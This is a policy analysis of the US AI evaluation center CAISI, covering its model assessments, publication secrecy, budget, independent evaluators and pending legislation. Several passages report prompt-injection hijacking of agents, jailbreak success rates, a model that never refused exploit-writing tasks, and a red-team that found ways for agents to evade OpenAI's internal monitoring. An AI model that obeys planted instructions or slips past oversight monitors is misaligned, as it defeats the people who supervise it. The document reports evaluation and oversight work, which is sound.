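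The cost finding reversed one of CAISI's earlier results. In its first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, CAISI had found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. CAISI published the new result even though it favored a Chinese company, which is good evidence that the testers didn't adjust their findings to suit the administration.

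The administration's presentation was less neutral. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes Commerce Secretary Lutnick saying the report showed "American AI dominates". CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In the security tests, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those based on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

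Two months later, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released.

In an assessment published in July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a model six months older, and in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, had rated its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI replied that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding but scored significantly below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

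The hijacking test in this assessment is relevant to the benefits office's worry about letters with hidden instructions. CAISI planted attacks in the emails, calendar entries and documents of a simulated office. For each situation, it used one set of cases to choose the best of 31 public attacks and another set to measure how often that attack worked. None of the chosen attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. But when CAISI used software that kept searching for attacks tailored to the model, GLM-5.2 was hijacked sooner than the closed American models. An office that tried only well-known attacks would have overestimated the model's safety.

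GLM-5.2's refusals also depended on how testers phrased the request. It turned down most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused any of the ten tasks that required it to write a working attack. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether.

The last of the five was a joint test by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, published in late July as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of an attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 40 percent. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even the upper figure is weak evidence of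 how the model would perform against a well-protected company.

### Whether CAISI follows NIST's advice

NIST's draft benchmark practices came out in January 2026, so it is fair to compare the three later reports with them.

| Advice | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describe the setup | Mostly | In detail | Partly |
| State the uncertainty | Combined score only | Nearly every score | Exploit scores, but not the network attack |
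| Share results for each task | No | No | Counts of tasks at each stage |
| Qualify the claims | Partly | Yes | Yes |

CAISI's reporting improved between May and July. The GLM-5.2 assessment, for example, discloses that a special prompt from Z.ai raised mathematics scores by 5 to 10 percent and warns that tests through Z.ai's own service might give different results. CAISI also explains that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators' because of differences in prompts, agent software and budgets.

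The margins of error on ExploitBench seem too narrow, as they did in mathematics. In this benchmark, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, models attack 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model can earn up to 16 "flags" per flaw for progress toward a full attack. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 percent of them, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. That error matches a calculation that treats three runs of 41 × 16 flags as 1,968 independent results: √(0.214 × 0.786 / 1,968) = 0.009. The other models' errors fit the same calculation.

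The flags aren't independent, because an agent that can take control of a program can usually crash it too. If a model's average score per flaw had a standard deviation of 20 points across the flaws, its standard error for similar flaws would be 20/√41, or about 3 points. The large gaps between models would still be clear after this correction. But all 41 flaws are in one piece of software, so this test doesn't show how well the models would attack other software. Kimi K3's combined hacking score relied on this benchmark alone, and UK AISI and CAISI acknowledged that this made the score less certain.

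GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score is 21.4 percent in the GLM-5.2 assessment but 24 percent in the Kimi K3 report, and the difference is unexplained. The testers may have rerun the benchmark or changed the setup. Results for each task would help explain the difference, and because ExploitBench is public, CAISI could release them without revealing any secret questions.

CAISI also left out information that affects how far readers can trust the results. None of the three reports gives how often models recognized they were being tested, and that recognition could have changed how often they refused. CAISI also doesn't report whether it searched these transcripts for cheating, although it had built a tool to detect it and advised other evaluators to look for it.

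### What American developers share

CAISI needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed American model before release. It made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026, NIST announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST said that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Action Plan and Lutnick's instructions.

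The agreements are voluntary. CAISI gets access to models before release and exchanges information with the developers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. CAISI can test in classified settings and study versions with reduced or no safeguards.

For comparison in its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without system-level safeguards, such as separate filters that block dangerous answers. The models still had their trained tendency to refuse, so their scores may be too low if an attacker could remove that as well.

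There appears to be no public commitment to release results under these agreements. In late 2024, the center and its British counterpart published results from joint pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model. NIST's list of the center's work includes such tests only under the center's old name. A developer can describe the center's findings in its own safety report, but the developer then chooses what to disclose.

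### DualChem

Scale AI has published results from a different kind of partnership with CAISI. In October 2026, it released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. For instance, the same process might make a useful material or a dangerous one. Scale told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale keeps the data private.

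Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67 percent correctly. With 600 questions, the choice of questions alone gives that top score a margin of error of about ±4 points.

More importantly, Scale found that models were no more likely to refuse questions with high risk and little benefit than questions with low risk and high benefit. Models often identified a possible harmful use for a question and answered anyway. Their ratings of how serious the danger was also differed considerably from the experts'.

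Answering most of these questions may be reasonable, since chemists ask them for good reasons and a model that refused them all would be useless in a laboratory. It is harder to defend refusals that have no relationship to risk. Scale also presents the benchmark as a measure of how much a model helps a novice, but no novices took part. Accuracy could overstate that help, because a beginner who gets a wrong answer half the time may be unable to tell which answers are wrong. It could also understate the help if the beginner keeps asking follow-up questions.

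### What changed in June 2026

In June 2026, the Trump administration told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes this to *The Wall Street Journal*, which cited several people familiar with the matter. Members of Congress started asking about the missing reports in August. By November, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described the center as having "stopped publishing its research".

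That description is too broad. NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, and the Kimi K3 assessment followed six days later. CAISI then helped publish the October practices on AI incidents and released its draft on uplift studies in November. In early December, NIST's list of AI news shows no model evaluation newer than the Kimi K3 assessment. That gap of four and a half months is only weak evidence that CAISI has completely stopped publishing evaluations. The list is incomplete, since it omits the GLM-5.2 assessment, and CAISI had earlier gone more than five months without publishing an evaluation, from November 2025 to May 2026.

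The scope of the June instruction is also unclear. If it applied to all leading models, officials must have relaxed it or made exceptions in July. If it applied only to American models, it halted a type of report that CAISI doesn't seem to have published since it was renamed in June 2025. The American-only reading fits the public record better, except that the GLM-5.2 assessment includes detailed hacking scores for three American models. Officials were apparently willing to release those scores in a report mainly about a Chinese model.

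Decisions about publication may also be moving closer to the president's staff. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. ABC News later reported that the arrangement was informal. Critics fear that officials could soften or withhold findings that embarrass the technology industry, while supporters think the move could give the center more influence.

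### The unpublished testing framework

An executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework for testing whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. The White House finished the framework by the deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tests are meant to take place before a model's general release, and the government can only invite developers to take part.

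The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final. It did not release the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using it, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, wrote that the process could still affect how companies develop and use advanced AI. For example, a developer might delay a release or add safeguards because of a test result, and its customers would not learn why.

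The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request documents from federal agencies, and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director later sent the nonprofit a letter refusing to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The law exempts classified information and trade secrets, so the government may have good grounds to withhold some pages, but those exemptions would be harder to apply to a general description of how the tests work.

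### Secrecy and disclosure

Security is a strong reason to keep some kinds of information secret. A criminal could use a transcript of a model breaking into a program as instructions. Some tests for chemical or nuclear risks depend on classified knowledge. Developers also share unreleased models voluntarily, and they might stop if CAISI published details that helped a competitor.

Even a score published without further detail can help an attacker, because someone who reads that GLM-5.2 never refused to write exploits knows which free model to download. ABC News contrasts AI testing with federal car crash tests, whose results the government shares with the public, but a crash-test score doesn't help anybody cause a crash. Publishing the GLM-5.2 finding also alerts defenders, and CAISI evidently decided in July that this was worth the risk.

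Disclosure helps outsiders find mistakes in government tests, as it has with public benchmarks. Outsiders know about the discrepancy in GLM-5.2's scores and the narrow margins on ExploitBench only because CAISI published its numbers. Disclosure also matters to agencies that buy models. They can learn from CAISI's reports how easily someone could hijack several Chinese models, but they have much less independent evidence about the American models they are more likely to buy.

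Readers also can't tell whether the published reports are typical if officials can withhold any of them. Even if every CAISI evaluation were accurate, the public would still get a distorted picture, because officials publish full reports on Chinese models' weaknesses but may keep American models' weaknesses classified.

The government could publish much more than it does and still keep sensitive material secret. After an American model's release, CAISI could publish the version tested, the names of the benchmarks, the budgets, and the scores with margins of error. The July reports already include most of these details for the American models in their comparisons, so it is hard to argue that such scores are always too dangerous to release. CAISI could still withhold the questions and transcripts, and delay any result that points to a security flaw until the developer has fixed it.

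The metrics in the August framework are probably even less sensitive. Participating companies have to know roughly what the tests measure, so keeping the metrics secret mainly hides them from outside researchers, who could tell the government if a metric was poor.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which protected it from the charge that it picked them based on the results. It could similarly protect itself from the charge of publishing selectively by announcing, before each test, which results it will release and when.

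## Money, staff and the role of independent evaluators

CAISI could announce its publication plans in advance at almost no cost, but it needs staff and computing power to test more models and write more guidance. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September. Congress provided $10 million of that. The other $5 million was half of a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government computer systems.

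In its 2026 instructions, Congress set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI research but provided only "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending. NIST could therefore have given CAISI less than $10 million without disobeying Congress.

### The budget for 2027

The Trump administration asked Congress for a large increase in the center's budget for fiscal 2027. IFP puts the request at $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a NIST slide deck, shows a proposed rise from $11 million to $28 million to test commercial AI systems, study Chinese models and assess the state of AI progress.

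The same request would cut NIST's overall laboratory programs budget by 14 percent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The House's version is slightly lower, at $725.4 million. NIST planned to protect AI from the cuts, but it would have less money to draw on if the center needed help. Other parts of NIST also do evaluation work, such as the division that runs the AI Technology Evaluation.

Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by early December. A stopgap law was due to expire on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (2026). Under such a law, agencies generally keep spending at the previous year's rate, so CAISI can't yet count on the increase. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026. Unless NIST has found other money, the center probably began fiscal 2027 with closer to $10 million than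 $15 million.

### Staff and leadership

Neither NIST nor the Department of Commerce appears to publish a headcount for the center, so outsiders can't say exactly how many people have left. In February 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all of NIST's probationary employees expected dismissal. New federal employees are usually on probation for a year or two, and the center was little more than a year old, so such a cut would have hit it especially hard.

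The center has also had trouble keeping a director. ABC News reported that the administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, the Commerce Department confirmed (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since then, while also running the rest of the agency.

Around the time of the April firing, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center, according to a report that Reuters relayed in October. CAISI's senior staff have worked under two directors and an acting director in less than a year, with two White House officials also involved. That has probably made it harder for them to recruit people whom AI companies would pay several times as much.

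### What a fully funded center would cost

IFP estimated that the center would need $84 million a year to do all its "AI readiness" tasks in the Action Plan, and $26 million for a minimal version. It grouped the tasks into four kinds of work, asked members of leading evaluation organizations about staffing, and compared the results with figures for similar bodies.

| Work | Yearly cost in the full version | What the minimal version could do |
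| --- | --- | --- |
| Bring AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | Hire some experts, but run no hackathons |
| Develop tests and standards | $24.6 million | Write baseline standards |
| Follow AI progress and run tests | $13.7 million | Run core tests for the gravest risks |
| Share findings and work with industry and other countries | $10.2 million | Hold the twice-yearly meetings and keep a small standards team |
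| Support staff, overhead, contracts and computing | About $32 million | A smaller share of each |

The basic unit is one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. IFP started from a salary of $195,200, the top of the normal federal scale in Washington, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and NIST's internal costs. It then added 10 percent for overhead, and on top of that sum another 10 percent for contracts and grants and 8 percent for computing:

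total = staff cost × 1.10 × 1.18

With these figures, $84 million would pay for about 185 people, $15 million for 33, and $10 million for 22. The last two headcounts are only a rough guide to the center's real size, since other agencies can lend it staff and the salary is too high for administrative jobs.

The published parts don't quite add up to the total. The four kinds of work cost $52 million. IFP assumes one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, and adding them and the percentages gives $74 million to $79 million. The rest may be in the detailed spreadsheet behind the estimate, and the gap is small next to the effect of the assumptions themselves:

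| Change | New total |
| --- | --- |
| Pay is 20 percent higher | $101 million |
| Computing costs three times as much | $95 million |
| Developing tests costs half as much | $65 million |
| The center only develops and runs tests | $63 million |

Pay matters most because every other cost is a percentage of it. IFP acknowledges that its flat rate is too low for senior researchers.

The computing budget also looks tight, at less than $6 million. Suppose CAISI repeated the UK AI Security Institute's 71 hacking exercises five times for each of 20 models a year, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. At an average price of $5 per million tokens, this one set of tests could cost almost $1.8 million, nearly a third of the computing budget.

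The third row concerns IFP's most doubtful assumption, that a finished test "can run for many years" before it needs major changes. Benchmarks tend to go out of date within months, so CAISI will probably have to keep replacing its tests, and the $24.6 million looks like a permanent cost. If IFP is right, the center could spend much less on development after the first wave of tests, or move those engineers to other work.

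None of these changes brings the total anywhere near $15 million. The estimate is therefore good evidence that the White House gave the center far more work than its budget covers, even though IFP is campaigning for a larger budget. But the shortfall doesn't excuse every gap, since even the minimal version includes the twice-yearly meetings, and a meeting of fifty testers costs very little.

### The British comparison

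The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year, or roughly $80 million, according to ABC News. IFP's full version would match the British institute's budget. But the two bodies don't have identical jobs, because the British institute does a good deal of basic research, such as its study of token budgets, while the Action Plan spreads such research across at least three American agencies.

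IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of total government spending that Britain devotes to its institute. That figure looks much too high. The federal government spends roughly four times as much as the British one, so the equivalent of an $80 million institute would be a little over $300 million. IFP may have used a narrower measure of spending. The comparison in dollars is more useful anyway, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

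Congress could appropriate more money. IFP also suggests that NIST's leaders move funds from other laboratories. The gap between $15 million and $84 million equals about 8 percent of NIST's laboratory funding, which the administration already wants to cut by 14 percent. Other agencies could buy tests from CAISI. For instance, a large benefits agency could pay for one good evaluation of a letter-sorting model and share the results with its local offices.

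IFP also makes a riskier suggestion, that a new foundation pay for fellowships and partnerships at the center, though not for its core work. A bill called the EPIC Act would create the foundation, through which companies and charities could support NIST's work. If an AI developer helped pay for the fellows who test its models, the center would have the same conflict of interest that outside evaluators are trying to avoid.

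### What independent evaluators need

An independent evaluator tests AI systems but is neither their developer nor part of the government. The AI Action Plan's five evaluation actions refer to such organizations only as part of the "research community" that should attend CAISI's meetings. Lutnick's instructions to CAISI mention voluntary agreements with evaluators, but neither document covers the conditions evaluators work under.

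Independent evaluators first need access. A customer's account is enough to test how well a model sorts letters, but not to find out how a developer supervises its own AI agents. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its agents from inside the company. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error.

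Researchers without an invitation also need legal protection. Suppose a graduate student sends a commercial letter-sorting model hundreds of letters with hidden instructions to see how often it follows them. The supplier's terms of use may forbid this, and its software may mistake her for a criminal. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks developers to commit not to take legal action against good-faith safety research and not to suspend the accounts of people who do it. The second commitment matters more from day to day, because a developer can end a study overnight by suspending an account, without going to court. A developer's promise is still weaker than a law, since the developer decides what counts as good faith.

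Financial dependence is harder to fix. An evaluator that gets a quarter of its income from one developer knows it could lose that income if it writes a harsh report. It can please the developer without falsifying anything, by choosing an easier test, stopping at a lower token budget or describing a worrying result as preliminary. Each choice is defensible on its own, so the bias is difficult to prove.

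Evaluators also need the freedom to publish what they find. An evaluator that accepted terms as strict as the NIST consortium's rule on public statements would be useful to the developer but not to the benefits office.

Common standards would make results comparable and give an evaluator something to cite when a developer objects to a test. An evaluator can defend its token budget more easily if it followed a published rule than if it chose the budget itself.

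### The clearinghouse proposal

In September 2026, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh proposed a way to meet several of these needs at once. Their memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), has four recommendations:

- Create a federal clearinghouse that oversees the firms that audit AI systems.
- Accredit these firms against minimum standards.
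- Pay for audits through an industry fee that developers can choose to join, so that new audit firms can survive.
- Let the clearinghouse decide which firm audits which developer.

Developers, or evaluators they picked, run most of the AI safety tests that require inside access. The memo goes further and says that claims about AI safety rely entirely on such developers and evaluators, but CAISI and university researchers also test models.

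Garcia and Siegel Singh compare their plan with the rules for cars, toys, aircraft, drugs and company accounts. Accounting is the closest match, since an independent board oversees the auditors of American public companies. But those companies still choose and pay their own auditors, and toy makers choose from a list of approved laboratories. The clearinghouse would go further by assigning the auditor.

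Having the clearinghouse assign auditors addresses their financial incentive to go easy on developers. Suppose ten accredited firms can do a certain kind of audit, and the clearinghouse picks one at random each time. Each firm has a 1 in 10 chance of getting a developer's next audit, however harsh its last report was. If the developer chose the auditor, a harsh report could reduce that chance to almost zero.

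The draw works only if there are enough firms to choose from. Few organizations can test whether a frontier model would help someone make biological weapons, and if only two of them qualify, the developer will get one or the other. The fourth recommendation therefore depends on the third, and it might take years to attract enough competent firms.

The opt-in fee is a more serious weakness. A developer that expects a bad result can decline to join, so the audits would tend to cover the companies that need them least. GSA could change that by preferring models with a clearinghouse audit, because developers that stayed out would then lose federal sales.

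### Capture, cost and premature standards

Capture means an overseer starts to serve those it oversees. An industry fee creates some risk of this, because a large developer could threaten to leave the scheme and stop paying. The clearinghouse could reduce the risk by collecting fees several years in advance.

Political capture is harder to prevent. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions on agencies' expertise and independence have made it harder for federal agencies to provide neutral oversight, so they want private firms to do the audits under federal supervision. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body, and officials could pressure it by changing who gets accredited. Siegel Singh told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Publishing the accreditation rules and the method of the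 draw would at least make interference visible.

The cost depends on how deep the audits go. At IFP's rate, a team of six would cost about $2.1 million a year. Placing one team at each of five developers would cost $10.5 million, slightly more than Congress gave CAISI for 2026, so an industry fee is the realistic way to pay for them. A leading developer could easily afford $2.1 million, but the same fee could stop a university laboratory from releasing a model. A fee that rose with revenue or computing would solve most of that problem.

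The objection about premature standards is the strongest, because without universal AI tests it is unclear what the clearinghouse would accredit firms to do. It could begin by accrediting them for competence and conduct rather than for running fixed tests. For example, it could give each applicant 100 transcripts, ten of which contain a hidden case of cheating, and accept only firms that find at least eight. It could also require firms to disclose their funding and report every choice they make in setting up an evaluation. Pass marks for the models themselves should come later.

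### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two developers have arranged to work with outside evaluators without a federal scheme. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of its own employees. The following month, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with four organizations.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
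| --- | --- | --- |
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organization |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

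METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, is an early indication of what evaluators can achieve with inside access. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period. In a separate review, METR wrote that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, a criticism Anthropic would probably have blocked if it could silence its evaluator.

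But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but readers can't check it, and they have to take the central estimate largely on METR's word.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks. But those examiners represent a regulator, and a bank can't remove them for reaching conclusions it dislikes, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. METR is also part of both arrangements, so a blind spot in its methods could affect what the public learns about two of the leading developers.

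On balance, these agreements strengthen the case for a federal role, because neither applies to any other developer and the two companies chose their own evaluators. They do make federal action less urgent in one respect, since the government doesn't have to pay for or negotiate this access itself. They also give CAISI terms it could ask other developers to match.

Checking developers' redactions to evaluators' reports would be a good first task for CAISI. An official could read the full report in confidence and state publicly whether the removed passages were as sensitive as the developer claimed and whether the evidence supported the evaluator's conclusion. A few people could do this for every embedded evaluator, so even the center's current budget might cover it.

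### Bills in Congress

Several bills would put the center into law. Obernolte, Foushee and colleagues' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) was the furthest along in June. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032.

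That is less than the administration requested for 2027 alone. An authorization also only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire. That cap could matter as much as the budget, because the center competes with AI companies for staff.

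The committee also approved a bill for a voluntary NIST program to track flaws in AI systems. The program would give the graduate student somewhere to report that a model obeys hidden instructions, but it wouldn't by itself stop the supplier from closing her account.

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published a much broader discussion draft on 2 June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would authorize $100 million a year for the center for three years, according to FedScoop. That is close to what IFP's full version would cost. The draft would also let the center pay technical experts more than normal federal limits allow, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

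The draft also comes closest to putting the accreditation of evaluators into law. CAISI would license "independent verification organizations" to audit frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Developers would have to report any potential hazard the auditors found and pay $1 million for each violation. A license shows that an auditor is competent, but Congress would still have to decide who chooses and pays the auditor, the problem the clearinghouse's draw is meant to solve.

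Industry critics objected to the audits and the data sharing. Civil society groups, safety advocates and unions objected to the part that would override many state AI laws. Congress could license auditors without overriding state laws.

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A law would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing or reshaping the center by announcement. To protect the center's findings from political pressure, Congress would also have to require the center to publish them, because its staff would still work for the president.
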